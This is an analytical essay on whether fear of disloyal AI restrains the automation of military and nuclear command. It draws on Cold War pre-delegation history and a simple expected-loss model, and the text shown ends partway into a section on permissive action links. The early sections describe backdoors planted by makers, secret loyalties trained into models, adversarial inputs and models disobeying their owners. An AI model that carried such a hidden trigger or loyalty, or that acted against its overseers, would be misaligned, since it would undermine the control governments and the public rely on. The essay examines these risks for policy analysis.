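# Whether fear of disloyal AI restrains automation of military and state command systems

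## What the question is and how it can be tested

A military command system consists of the people, procedures and equipment through which a government decides to use force and passes on the order. Governments have automated parts of this work since the early Cold War. They use computers to detect incoming missiles, some air-defence batteries can choose and engage targets by themselves, and AI models now sort intelligence and suggest courses of action. Yet governments have usually left the decision to fire to a person, especially with nuclear weapons.

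One explanation for restraint in automating command is that leaders distrust the machine. A government that automates command depends on a system that an enemy might tamper with, that its maker might secretly control, or that might disobey orders unprompted. Leaders who take this danger seriously may prefer to leave the decision with an officer they can question and, if necessary, arrest.

The claim to be tested is that states keep humans in command *because* they fear that machines could be subverted or could fail to obey. The danger is easy to demonstrate, and officials who mention it are fairly easy to find, but neither kind of evidence shows that this fear is what restrains automation. Governments have many other reasons to keep people in command, and a government that fears its machines can try to make them more secure and reliable instead.

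### Five failures

A malfunction is an unintended breakdown, such as a sensor misreading a radar echo or a programming error sending a missile after a friendly aircraft. It is the most familiar way for an automated weapon to go wrong, and it has nothing to do with loyalty.

In outside subversion, an enemy deliberately changes what the system does. Avin and Amadae (2019), in *Autonomy and machine learning at the interface of nuclear weapons*, described two ways to do this. An attacker can find a bug in the code and use it to take control. If the system learned its behaviour from data, the attacker can also craft an input that reliably makes it do the wrong thing, such as misidentify an object in an image. Machine learning makes this kind of attack harder to rule out, because developers cannot inspect learned behaviour as closely as rules that a person wrote.

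The maker may also keep control of what it sells. It can install a backdoor, a hidden feature that makes the system behave differently when a trigger appears. It can also train an AI model to have a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to advance a particular actor's interests. In one of Avin and Amadae's scenarios, a country tries to become the supplier of components for its adversary's military systems. Even without a hidden feature, a company that can switch off or alter a model at will has power over any army that relies on it.

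A system may also disobey on its own, with no outsider involved. The rule-following machines of the Cold War had little scope for this, but a trained model can learn to pursue something other than what its owner wanted. Such disobedience is hard to distinguish from malfunction. The best test is probably competence, since a malfunctioning system does its job badly, while a disobedient one skilfully does something its authority did not want.

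Finally, a person with lawful access may misuse a system that works perfectly. The political scientist Peter Feaver and the cyber-security analyst Kenneth Geers describe this problem in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, their study of pre-delegation, which is permission given in advance for subordinates to use weapons under stated conditions. A commander who may have to fire after losing all contact with the president must already hold everything needed to issue a valid order. Feaver and Geers conclude that such a commander can make an unauthorised order look authorised to everyone further down the chain. An obedient machine does not prevent this, and may make the problem worse by replacing crew members who might have refused the order.

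A disloyal system is an automated system that acts against the wishes of the authority it serves, whether because outsiders have subverted it, its maker controls it, or it disobeys on its own. The term describes the system's behaviour and implies nothing about motives. It excludes malfunction and insider misuse, where the disloyal party is a human.

Officials rarely draw these distinctions. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the Department of Defense policy usually known as Directive 3000.09, puts nearly all of these concerns under the word "failure". Its list of causes runs from human error and coding mistakes to "enemy cyber-attacks or infiltration into the industrial supply chain". This broad category suits engineers, who have to prevent an unintended attack whatever its cause, but it makes it harder to tell what the Pentagon was afraid of. A general who calls a system untrustworthy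 may mean that it breaks down or that the enemy can get into it, and only the first is an ordinary engineering complaint.

Some politicians distinguish more precisely between malfunction and subversion. In June 2026 the Office of Senator Gallego published six questions to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about autonomous weapons, including how the Pentagon would prevent friendly fire and, separately, whether it had assessed efforts by adversaries to deliberately cause or exploit incidents in order to undermine American basing and overflight rights. The first of these covers malfunction, and the second covers subversion as well as cases where an enemy only exploits an accident.

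### Always, never, and who decides

Nuclear planners faced the underlying problem long before people worried about AI. Political leaders wanted nuclear weapons to be available at all times, even after a surprise attack, but never used by accident or without proper authority. This is called the always/never dilemma, and many steps towards one goal weaken the other. A coded lock that stops a rogue crew from firing also stops a loyal crew whose codes never arrive. Advance permission to fire, of the kind President Eisenhower gave in the 1950s, allows the force to respond even if the capital is destroyed, but it also increases the number of people who can start a war.

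Feaver and Geers described a third demand, which turns the dilemma into a trilemma. Leaders wanted far tighter civilian control over nuclear weapons than over conventional forces. This demand differs from "never". If command passed automatically to the next most senior general whenever the civilian leaders died, the weapons would still work and every launch would come from the officer the rules put in charge, but civilians would have handed the decision to the military. Feaver and Geers doubted that American civilian leaders would ever agree to cede so much power, or that the Supreme Court would necessarily uphold the arrangement. Officers and civilians can want different things in a crisis. An officer may feel pressure to use weapons before the enemy destroys them, when a civilian would rather lose them than widen the war.

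Johnson (2023), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare*, defined positive control, which serves "always", as the features and procedures that allow the release of nuclear forces when the proper authority commands it. Negative control, which serves "never", consists of the features that inhibit their use otherwise. An enemy can attack either one. Johnson's examples of failures of positive control include a cyber-attack before launch and the poisoning of data on which a system depends. Spoofing and false-flag operations can cause negative control to fail by tricking a force into firing.

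Avin and Amadae restated the same demands as a rule for computer security. The system must always allow authorised people to detect a threat and launch a response, and must never allow unauthorised people to launch. Disloyalty threatens both requirements. A subverted launch system might fire without an order, or it might fail to fire when ordered, which an enemy planning a first strike would much prefer.

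Automating retaliation would therefore let a country respond even after decapitation, an attack that kills or cuts off the leaders who could order a response. An enemy who knew this would have less reason to try such an attack. The Soviet Union built its Perimeter system with that threat in mind. But automation could also cause a launch that nobody wanted. Johnson reported a consensus among the nuclear-armed powers in 2023 that the danger of an accidental exchange outweighed any benefit from automating retaliation. Johnson did not give betrayal by the machine as a reason.

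### Where the human stands

In debates about automated weapons, a human is *in* the loop if they must approve each action, *on* the loop if they can only supervise the system and stop it, and *out of* the loop if they have no part in the action.

The Pentagon's vocabulary matches this one only roughly. In Directive 3000.09, a semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. This category includes operator-supervised weapons, whose engagements a person can stop before the damage becomes unacceptable. As an example of the imperfect match, a homing missile that locks on after launch counts as semi-autonomous, even though nobody may be able to call it back. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) found no agreement on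 what an autonomous weapon is.

American policy does not require a human in the loop, though many people believe it does. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a think-tank analysis from before the 2023 revision, pointed out that the phrase never appears in Pentagon policy, and the 2023 text does not contain it either. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Most new autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. Supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attack are exempt from that review if they target objects rather than people. This exemption applies where events move too fast for a person to approve each shot.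 President Trump ordered a rewrite of the directive in June 2026, due by early September according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

An officer can also remain formally in the loop, approving each step, while having less and less influence over the decision. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) wrongly states that the directive mandates human involvement in every engagement, but its account of how the human role erodes is useful. At first the system only offers analysis and the operator decides. As the system takes over filtering and ranking options, the operator becomes a supervisor who has little time to reflect and chooses from the options it presents. With still more autonomy, human influence shifts to the people who designed and authorised the system. Keeping such an officer in place gives a government little protection against a disloyal system that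 controls what the officer sees.

### A simple model of the choice

A small calculation shows what a government is trading when it automates. Let P be the chance of an enemy attack in a given year, *a* the chance that the force fails to act when needed, *n* the yearly chance that it acts without authority, and C the cost of either disaster. Then

yearly expected loss = P × *a* × C + *n* × C

The first term is the price of failing at "always", and the second is the price of failing at "never".

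The figures in this example are invented. A force under human control has a 0.20 chance of failing to act, because an attack may kill its leaders or cut its communications, and some crews may refuse. Its yearly chance of unauthorised use is 0.0005. An automated system has only a 0.02 chance of failing to act, but its yearly chance of unauthorised use is twice as high, at 0.001. The table gives the expected loss as a fraction of C.

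| Yearly chance of attack | Human system | Automated system |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.00070 | 0.00102 |
| 0.28% | 0.00106 | 0.00106 |
| 1% | 0.00250 | 0.00120 |
| 5% | 0.01050 | 0.00200 |

The break-even chance of attack is the difference in *n* divided by the difference in *a*, which is 0.0005 / 0.18, or about 0.28%. Above that, the automated system has the lower expected loss, even though it is twice as likely to act without authority. So a government that fears disloyal machines and estimates the danger correctly could still automate.

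C does not appear in the break-even formula. If both disasters are equally bad, their size does not affect the choice, so the horror of accidental nuclear war is not by itself an argument for keeping a human in command. But if an unauthorised launch were ten times as bad as a failure to respond, the break-even chance of attack would rise tenfold, to about 2.8%. One reason to weight it that way is that retaliation cannot undo the attack that provoked it, as Johnson noted, so its value lies mainly in deterrence. But then P is not fixed. A force that is certain to respond may make an attack less likely, and the formula leaves out this advantage of automation.

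The larger problem is that nobody knows *n* for a machine. Raising the invented figure from 0.001 to 0.005 moves the break-even point from 0.28% to 2.5%. Experience will not settle which figure is right, because a government would need about 3,000 years of operation without an incident to be 95% confident that the yearly chance is below 0.001. Even that would prove little about a backdoor, since a system with a hidden trigger behaves perfectly until somebody uses it. The model also treats every year and every unit as independent. But an enemy who has subverted a system will wait for the day of the attack, so the danger shows up in *a* when the system is needed most. One flaw in shared software can also affect the whole force at once, which is a larger problem than one mutinous crew.

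The calculation already includes human disloyalty, since the human system's *n* accounts for officers who might fire without orders and its *a* accounts for those who might refuse to fire. Suppose that a ruler has reason to fear a coup and puts the yearly chance of unauthorised use by officers at 0.002. The automated system is then better on both *n* and *a*, and the ruler should prefer it however unlikely an attack may be. Distrust can therefore push a government towards automation as easily as away from it, depending on whether it distrusts its officers or its machines more. Evidence that leaders feared their machines means little without evidence of how much they trusted their officers.

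### What would count as evidence

Three questions decide whether a historical case supports the claim.

One test is whether decision-makers voiced the fear at the time. Minutes, orders and letters from the period are better evidence than memoirs, and they must show concern about disloyalty, not just about malfunction, such as a complaint that a system is immature or prone to false alarms. The absence of such statements is weaker evidence against the fear than it may seem, because so much of the record is secret. Feaver and Geers called the public history of nuclear pre-delegation murky and full of holes, even after a series of declassifications.

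*Did restraint follow?* Restraint means that a government declined to automate a decision, delayed automating it, or returned it to a person. Other responses to the same fear leave just as much automated, such as changing suppliers, using several at once, testing the system more thoroughly, isolating it from outside networks, or adding locks and seals that make tampering difficult.

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered agencies to ensure that no company or adversary could disable, degrade or secretly modify an AI system on which American forces depend. This order plainly expresses the fear of disloyal AI, yet the same document told agencies to adopt AI faster. Its remedies were contract clauses, models from several vendors, and a programme of testing and verification. The fear therefore changed how the government buys AI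 but did not slow the buying.

These substitutes are not always complete. Avin and Amadae pointed out that the usual ways of securing a computer, such as cutting it off from networks and restricting what it can do, also restrict autonomy, because complex autonomous behaviour needs many inputs and functions. A government that isolates a system thoroughly may therefore make it less autonomous, whether or not it means to. Avin and Amadae also reported that awareness of such threats had produced some reluctance to put machine learning into the core of nuclear command. That reluctance was evidence for the claim as of 2019, but the same awareness had also led to better security. They expected machine learning to arrive sooner in peripheral systems, such as communications satellites and planning simulators.

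*Does another explanation fit better?* Five rivals come up repeatedly. Each would leave somewhat different traces.

The most common alternative explanation for restraint is that AI is too unreliable. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) argues for human decisions in ground combat on this basis. In Afghanistan in 2009 Ramos, leading a platoon of US Army Rangers, authorised fire on a position that intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team had all seemed to confirm. It was the wrong position, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos accepts that AI might have caught the mistake by flagging contradictions between the reports, and that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open sea, but objects that software cannot judge intent in a street full of civilians and disguised fighters. This objection would apply even if nobody could subvert the software. If unreliability explains restraint,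 governments would be expected to automate more as performance improves, whereas a government worried about subversion would want better security first.

Restraint may also come from law, since a legal duty can keep a person in command whatever leaders think of the technology. But a law cannot explain restraint that came before it. In the United States, much of the law has yet to be enacted. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* described an uncertain path through Congress for a Senate bill on autonomous weapons and military AI in 2026.

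Automation also threatens officers' authority, and they may cite the dangers of AI because that sounds more respectable than defending their own position. If this is their motive, they would resist anything that reduces their discretion, including devices that make the force more obedient to political leaders.

Cost and lack of need could also explain restraint, though they are easy to overlook. Feaver and Geers judged that hardening communications against every possible attack would be prohibitively expensive, whereas giving permission to fire in advance costs almost nothing. A government may choose between human and technical arrangements on cost, with little thought to loyalty. It may also leave a person in charge because the person is fast enough and the radio still works. If that is the reason, the government would be expected to automate once an enemy jams the link or attacks faster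 than anyone can respond, even if the machine is no more trustworthy than before.

Several of these explanations can apply at once, and officials often give more than one. The strongest support for the claim would come from a case in which leaders who had said they feared losing control of a machine kept a human in command, even though the machine worked well, the law permitted its use and the need was pressing.

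## Advance permission to fire: Eisenhower's commanders and Saddam Hussein's

Pre-delegation gives a leader much the same choice as automated retaliation, though it relies on subordinates rather than a machine. A leader who fears dying in the first minutes of a war can leave orders with a subordinate, who must then decide whether the time has come to carry them out. The United States left such orders with senior officers from the 1950s, and Iraq appears to have left them with field commanders before the 1991 Gulf War. President Dwight Eisenhower largely trusted his generals, while Saddam Hussein trusted almost nobody, so comparing them helps show whether distrust of subordinates is enough to make a leader keep the decision to himself.

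### What Eisenhower allowed

American pre-delegation began with air defence. Until the mid-1950s any use of a nuclear weapon needed the president's explicit approval. In February 1955 a panel of scientists and engineers under James Killian, president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, urged Eisenhower to make nuclear warheads the main armament against Soviet bombers. The panel wanted to hit the bombers far from their targets, which left no time to call Washington. It therefore also recommended "advance authority for the instant use of atomic warheads". The panel thought the danger to people on the ground was slight, because the warheads were small and would explode at high altitude. Eisenhower signed the authorisation on 18 April 1956, according to *Deployments Had Dangerous Potential Because of Predelegation Arrangements* (2010), a collection of declassified documents from the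 National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. The first nuclear air-to-air rockets entered service in January 1957.

A broader authorisation followed on 22 May 1957. James Lay, the executive secretary of the National Security Council, summarised it in September 1958 in *Memorandum From Lay to Gray*. Commanders could use nuclear weapons to defend American territory against attack by air or sea, and to defend American forces abroad against Soviet or Chinese attack. They could also retaliate after a nuclear attack on the continental United States. None of the new permissions took effect until the Pentagon had written detailed instructions, the State Department had agreed to them and Eisenhower had approved them.

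The drafting took more than two years. Eisenhower approved a general text in early 1959, subject to revision, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff drew up separate instructions for individual commanders at the end of that year. The National Security Archive (2001) lists among those who held the authority the heads of the European Command, the Atlantic Command and the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the long-range bombers. The Secretary of Defense could also order retaliation if a nuclear attack had cut off the president and his successors.

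The conditions were fairly strict on paper. The SAC instructions, in the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, gave the likely loss of communications as the reason for delegating authority. That authority lasted only until the commander could reach the president or a successor. Each commander had to make sure he did not assume it "through accident or misinformation". He could retaliate only if a nuclear attack on the United States had happened, procedures approved by the president had confirmed it, and he could not reach the Joint Chiefs. The target had to be "the enemy identified as responsible for the attack".

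Commanders overseas could answer a conventional attack with nuclear weapons only if it threatened to destroy major American forces. They first had to do all they could to consult the president while still saving their forces. Even then, they could not strike Soviet territory unless the United States was also under attack. The National Security Archive drew these rules from a summary that McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, wrote for President Johnson in 1964, when the instructions were still much as Eisenhower had left them. Commanders could act almost automatically against incoming bombers and against submarines about to launch missiles. Eisenhower considered a nuclear explosion in the upper atmosphere or on the high seas much less serious than one on land.

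Eisenhower worried about how much room these rules left for judgement. In June 1958 he told a meeting that giving the authority to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out", though he accepted that the need for speed might require more delegation. He wanted only six or seven top commanders to read the instructions, and each would have to certify that he had shown them to no one else. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) describes how Eisenhower kept tightening the text so that it would not give the Pentagon and the commanders licence to use the weapons. In November 1959 he wrote to Thomas Gates, the deputy defense secretary, that the authority called for "the utmost discretion and understanding". He asked Gates to brief the commanders so that they would all interpret the instructions the same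 way.

In December 1958, Eisenhower asked whether a commander would decide that he had to destroy targets on land to protect the rest of the fleet if an enemy submarine fired two torpedoes into an aircraft carrier. He also recalled the *Panay*, an American gunboat that Japanese aircraft sank in China in 1937, as the kind of incident he did not want turned into a major war. Officials assured him that the separate instructions for each commander would deal with such cases. The record of this meeting, the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conference with the President*, also shows the always/never dilemma plainly. Eisenhower said he felt that control over the weapons was weakening as they spread to more bases. General Nathan Twining, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, agreed that dispersal reduced control, but warned that weapons stored elsewhere might not arrive in time.

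Secretary of State John Foster Dulles expected the instructions to leak, and feared that allied governments would then restrict the use of American weapons on their soil or expel American forces. Eisenhower spoke of "the weakness of coalitions" and cited Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist who treated war as a political act. He said civil authorities would be expected to seek control. He ordered a change to the draft so that commanders defending forces abroad could not violate agreements with the host country, but he also told the State Department to review those agreements and revise any that stood in the way of self-defence. Lay noticed that one clause had become weaker in the process, since it had originally required the consent of the country concerned and now required only compliance with whatever agreements existed.

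Lay found other loose wording. The draft defined an attack as a major assault, but elsewhere gave the example of a single submarine trying to slip into a major American port. It let commanders assume that an unidentified attacker was Soviet or Chinese, and Lay asked whether it might be a Middle Eastern country. It also let a commander defend himself by striking attacking forces inside Soviet or Chinese territory, which could amount to retaliation if he used long-range weapons. Under any of these provisions, a loyal officer could have started a nuclear war while believing that he was following orders.

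### An order that nobody below could check

A bomber crew that receives an order to attack can check whether it carries the right codes and came through the right channel, but not whether the president is alive. Normally this does not matter, because nobody can supply the codes without the president's approval. Pre-delegation deliberately removes that safeguard, because a commander cut off from Washington must already hold everything his crews will look for. He can therefore send a valid-looking order in peacetime too.

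The conditions in the instructions could not prevent this, because the commander himself judged whether they applied. A crew could not tell from his order whether he had really tried to telephone the White House. Feaver and Geers write that the risk was tolerable only if commanders acted with complete integrity. Eisenhower's precautions relied on that integrity. He kept the number of commanders small, had them briefed in person and took great care over the wording. These steps affected what a commander understood and intended, but they did not make an unauthorised order physically harder to send.

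General Curtis LeMay, who ran SAC until 1957, is the obvious reason to doubt that this was enough. In 1950 he argued that senior officers had to be able to act if a surprise attack destroyed Washington, and he later believed he had gained that authority in practice. In 1957 he told a presidential commission that if he saw the Russians massing aircraft for an attack, he would destroy them "before they take off the ground". The 1959 instructions did not allow a commander to strike first. LeMay spoke before they existed and may have been boasting, but his remark gave a president reason to distrust his officers. General Thomas Power, LeMay's successor, was more careful and told Congress that he had "conditional authority" to use nuclear weapons. Feaver and Geers report both men's claims.

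General Earle Partridge, who commanded continental air defence, is a smaller and better documented example. In September 1957 he told *U.S. News and World Report* that the president had approved the use of any weapon against hostile aircraft "without reference to anybody". The authorisation was supposed to be secret, although the Pentagon had cleared the interview. A year later the Pentagon withdrew permission to discuss the subject, but Partridge disregarded the order because he thought it unclear whether it applied to his command. The deputy defense secretary told Eisenhower that he sympathised with Partridge's confusion. Partridge, who held advance nuclear authority, had hardly mutinied, but this was the kind of misreading that Eisenhower had been trying to prevent.

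Washington could also narrow the authority in a crisis. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, the rules for defending Florida allowed only conventional weapons. The air-defence commander, General John Gerhart, objected that his Nike-Hercules missile batteries had no conventional warheads in most places. The Joint Chiefs kept the restriction unless a "pattern of actions elsewhere" pointed to a general attack. The missile battalion that Gerhart had ordered to the Miami area carried only conventional warheads, so its commander could not have used nuclear weapons even if he had wanted to. Senior defence officials had not realised how completely the rest of the system depended on nuclear warheads.

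President Kennedy's advisers stated their fears more openly than Eisenhower's had. In January 1961 Bundy warned Kennedy that a subordinate who faced a large Russian attack and could not reach the president could "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative". Two years later Defense Secretary Robert McNamara said that pre-delegation was not in the national interest, because a commander might mistake an accidental launch or explosion for an all-out attack. He thought only the president should decide how to respond to an apparent nuclear attack. The National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) reports both statements.

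Bundy and McNamara were warning about bad judgement. The commander Bundy described would be acting within his instructions, and the one McNamara described would have made an honest mistake. Neither man seems to have had a disloyal general in mind, although many passages in the surviving documents are still censored. The warnings did not change the policy. Kennedy let Eisenhower's instructions stand, and in March 1964 McNamara himself recommended that Johnson approve an updated version.

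### The Furtherance instructions

By 1964 the instructions had the code name Furtherance. Johnson approved them on the understanding that they were basically the same as Eisenhower's. At the briefing that month, his military aide noted that a commander who could not reach the president should turn to the vice-president, and then to McNamara. But the vice-presidency was vacant, and the Speaker of the House was legally next in line. Even an officer determined to obey could therefore have taken orders from the wrong person.

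In October 1968 Johnson's new defense secretary, Clark Clifford, told him that the instructions required commanders to launch a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the United States came under attack and the president was dead or missing. This applied even if the attack was conventional or accidental, and even if one of the two countries had nothing to do with it. According to History News Network, the planned retaliation covered the entire Sino-Soviet bloc except Yugoslavia.

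Clifford recommended three changes, according to the National Security Archive's *Notes of the President's Meeting* (1968). Commanders would be able to retaliate against one country and to limit the response. They would answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons. There would be two documents instead of one, with the second summarizing nuclear agreements with foreign governments. Walt Rostow, the national security adviser, called the change essential and said of the old orders, "This was dangerous." General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, recommended approval and said that all the chiefs and commanders had been consulted. Johnson agreed the next day.

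Eisenhower's instructions to SAC had allowed retaliation only against the country responsible, and it is unclear how the orders had become so sweeping. Burr (2012) offers a likely explanation in *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed*. The American nuclear war plan of 1960 called for one massive attack on the whole Soviet bloc, including China. General David Shoup, the commandant of the Marine Corps, had protested that it was unfair to attack China if China had done nothing. A later version of the plan let the president spare particular countries, but the 1964 Furtherance instructions apparently did not tell commanders to do so in his absence, so a commander who wanted to hit only the guilty country may have had no orders that allowed it.

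The danger in 1968 came from obedience, since commanders who followed the old orders exactly could have destroyed a country that had not attacked. Clifford's remedy gave officers more discretion over the target and scale of a response, but took away their authority to answer a conventional attack with nuclear weapons. A president who mainly feared disloyal generals would have been unlikely to give them that extra discretion.

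In 1976 the United States reportedly planned to revoke some or all of the pre-delegation provisions dating from the 1950s. Feaver and Geers mention the plan without saying what prompted it, and without a known motive it cannot count as evidence that fear of disloyal officers led the United States to restrict pre-delegation. No public document shows how far the plan went, and Bruce Blair, a specialist on nuclear command at the Brookings Institution, found signs that pre-delegation continued until at least the late 1980s. The original reason for it had not gone away. According to the National Security Archive's *Declassified Pentagon History Provides Hair-Raising Scenarios of U.S. Vulnerabilities to Nuclear Attack*, the Defense Science Board, a panel of Pentagon advisers, concluded in 1978 that a president in Washington during a nuclear attack could either command the forces until he died or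 try to escape.

### Saddam Hussein's orders

Saddam Hussein feared that his own officers would overthrow him, and he organised his state to prevent it. Senior Iraqi officers interviewed after the American invasion of 2003 said that he chose commanders of the Special Republican Guard, which protected the regime from internal threats, for their family ties, stupidity and cowardice. He discouraged high-ranking officers from talking to each other, even about military matters, and placed informers in every unit. *Captured Documents* (Palkki, Woods and Baram, 2010) describes these methods, drawing on interviews and captured records.

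Yet before the 1991 war Saddam seems to have arranged for subordinates to use chemical and biological weapons without him. Years later, Iraq told United Nations inspectors that it had spread these weapons among airfields and other sites just before the fighting. They included 75 warheads for its Al Husayn missiles, at four sites. According to the Iraqi government, field commanders had authority to retaliate with them, but only if Baghdad came under nuclear attack.

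A recording of a meeting in about the second week of January 1991 supports part of this account. Saddam asks whether the people who would use the chemical and biological warheads and bombs already have them. Hussein Kamel, his son-in-law and the head of the weapons programmes, replies that chemical warheads are already at air bases, where the crews know how to arm them. Saddam wants everyone ready from 15 January, the United Nations deadline for Iraq to leave Kuwait. He names Riyadh, Jeddah and the cities of Israel as targets. He also says he will issue an order for a time when the crews can no longer hear his voice. They would then take the order from someone else and attack.

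The recording and the later declaration do not quite match. On the recording, Saddam plans for a substitute to give the final order, while the declaration describes commanders who could decide for themselves. He also lists targets without saying that Iraq would have to suffer a nuclear attack first. The two accounts may describe different stages of one plan, or Iraqi officials, who had a long record of deceiving inspectors, may have made an aggressive plan sound purely retaliatory to them. There is good evidence for some kind of advance order, but nobody has published an order to a missile unit that would establish its terms.

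Saddam probably did fear a nuclear attack. Palkki and colleagues found that he thought the United States might use nuclear weapons over the invasion of Kuwait even if Iraq did not use its chemical or biological weapons. His government studied the effects of nuclear strikes, rehearsed evacuating parts of Baghdad and dispersed the Republican Guard. He had also believed since the late 1970s that Washington wanted to topple him. Given these beliefs, an order that would remain in force after his death was a reasonable precaution, and it might also deter the Americans if they learned of it.

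How Saddam limited the risk is less clear. Iraq said it stored the special warheads separately from the missile bodies, so a crew would have had to bring them together before firing. This may have been a check on the crews, or just a way to protect the weapons from air raids and accidents. During the war with Iran in the 1980s, Saddam had given control of chemical weapons to the security agencies, which answered directly to him, and not to the military leadership. He may well have done the same in 1991, but that is an inference from his earlier practice.

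Events in March 1991 suggest commanders had no general permission. During the uprising that followed Iraq's defeat, someone with the forces around Najaf asked for permission to use "liquids" against the rebels. Kamel ordered officials in the chemical weapons programme to prepare the attack, and technicians filled bombs with nerve agent at an airbase. The bombs went on helicopters, so the episode is weak evidence about the missile units.

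During six weeks of bombing, Iraq fired conventionally armed missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia, but no commander is known to have fired a chemical or biological one, which is mildly reassuring about Iraqi discipline. However, nobody attacked Baghdad with a nuclear weapon, so the war did not test whether the advance order would have worked.

### What the two leaders were afraid of

Both leaders accepted some risk of unauthorised use because they feared decapitation more. The choice was clear for Eisenhower. Burr found that he had great confidence in his top commanders, and the meetings dealt mostly with ambiguous attacks, offended allies and careless wording. Eisenhower's case shows that fear of decapitation can outweigh a mild fear of disloyalty, which is not very surprising.

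Despite his extreme distrust, Saddam could delegate this authority without giving his officers much help against him, so his case is a less demanding test than it looks. He feared being overthrown, and a plotter in Baghdad needed tanks and the loyalty of the troops around the palace far more than a missile aimed at Tel Aviv. If Iraq's account is right, the permission would also have taken effect only after a nuclear attack on Baghdad, when Saddam might well have been dead and a coup would hardly have mattered to him. He might have refused to delegate command of the tanks around the capital, however useful that would have been in a war.

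The risk also depended on how long the delegation lasted. Eisenhower's instructions stayed in force for years, including long periods when an attack was unlikely, while Saddam gave his orders days before a war he expected. If the chance of unauthorised use by a commander were 0.2% a year, the total risk would be about 2% over ten years and about 0.02% over six weeks. Even if Saddam's commanders were ten times as likely as Eisenhower's to act without authorisation, six weeks of delegation would have carried a much smaller total risk than ten years. A government can therefore keep people in charge throughout peacetime and still hand over the decision when war seems close, as Saddam did.

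Distrust affected how both men delegated, but it did not stop either of them from delegating. Eisenhower insisted on exact wording and a small circle of commanders, and he refused to let authority pass further down, for example to the commander of an army in Europe, without his specific approval. Saddam probably relied on the security agencies and on keeping warheads apart from missiles.

### Officers and programs

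A government that automates retaliation also gives permission in advance, but to a program instead of an officer. Feaver and Geers thought the closest equivalent of pre-delegation for cyber-attacks might be an automated response, because such attacks can do their damage before a commander has time to collect evidence, and even an officer with full authority would be too slow. They considered this easy to allow for defensive actions such as blocking malicious code, but harder for counterattacks, since the attacker is often difficult to identify. Eisenhower had drawn a similar line when he gave air defence the freest permission and restricted attacks on Soviet territory.

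Officers have one large advantage over a program because they can notice when an instruction makes no sense. A commander whose carrier takes two torpedoes can consider what the president would want. A program follows a written definition of an attack, and Lay's memorandum shows how badly such definitions can go wrong even after senior officials have worked on them for months. A system that learned its behaviour from data might cope better with unforeseen cases, but its owners would have to trust its judgement as Eisenhower trusted his generals'. Officers lose their advantage if they have no discretion, as under the old Furtherance orders, which required commanders to do roughly what a simple program would have done.

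A government can also punish officers who disobey, but this matters less than it seems. Punishment deters people who care about their own future and expect the government to survive. It works well against lesser offenses, such as generals talking to magazines. But an officer willing to start a nuclear war without orders may not be thinking about a court martial, and a full nuclear exchange might leave nobody able to convene one. Pre-delegation therefore depended heavily on choosing the right people.

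Programs have an advantage over human commanders because engineers can run them through thousands of simulated attacks and read the rules they follow. No examination could have shown Eisenhower what LeMay would do on seeing Soviet bombers gather. Inspection works best for simple programs, and much less well for learned systems or for finding a hidden trigger. It also does not eliminate false alarms. A program that fires when it loses contact with the government and detects nuclear explosions is only as reliable as its communications and sensors, and an enemy might learn to imitate both signals. An enemy could have deceived McNamara's commander too, but a person might hesitate before firing.

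Copying is a mixed blessing. Once a program works, a government can install it at any number of sites, and an attack is then unlikely to destroy every copy. But the copies share their flaws. Suppose that seven officers hold advance authority, that each has a 50% chance of surviving an attack in a position to give orders, and that a survivor has a 90% chance of carrying out the order properly. If their fates are independent, the chance that nobody responds is

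(1 − 0.5 × 0.9)⁷ = 0.55⁷ ≈ 1.5%

Now put seven copies of one program at the same sites, with the same chance of survival, and suppose there is a 10% chance that the program contains a flaw or backdoor that stops it from responding. Any such fault affects every copy at once, so the chance that nothing responds is

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5⁷ ≈ 10.7%

These figures are invented, but the difference does not depend on their exact values. Adding officers keeps reducing the chance of no response, but adding copies of the program cannot bring it below 10%. Each extra officer might also fire without permission, so seven officers carry about seven times the risk of one. Extra copies need not multiply that risk in the same way, but a fault that made one fire could make all seven fire together.

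Real officers are less independent than the calculation assumes. They go through the same training, read the same instructions and may receive the same false warning. Under the old Furtherance orders, seven loyal commanders could all have made the same mistake about China.

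## Locks on nuclear weapons and the officers who resisted them

Eisenhower's precautions depended on the integrity of his commanders. In the early 1960s American weapons laboratories offered a safeguard that did not depend on it, a coded lock inside the nuclear weapon. The lock, called a permissive action link (PAL), keeps the weapon unusable until someone enters the right code. It uses a machine to guard against disloyal people, which reverses the usual worry about automated command.

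### How the lock works

A nuclear weapon cannot explode as intended until its electrical circuits have charged the unit that sets off the conventional explosives around the core. In a design that American engineers described in January 1961, a small decoder deep inside the weapon kept a switch in the arming circuits open. A cable connected the decoder to a socket that the crew could reach. The crew had to get the code from whoever held it and send it through the socket. If the code was right, the decoder closed the switch and the crew could arm the weapon as usual.

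The order to fire a nuclear weapon is a separate message from the code that unlocks it, and has its own codes to prove that it is genuine. A crew still needs the order after unlocking its weapons, and cannot carry out even a genuine order without the unlocking code.

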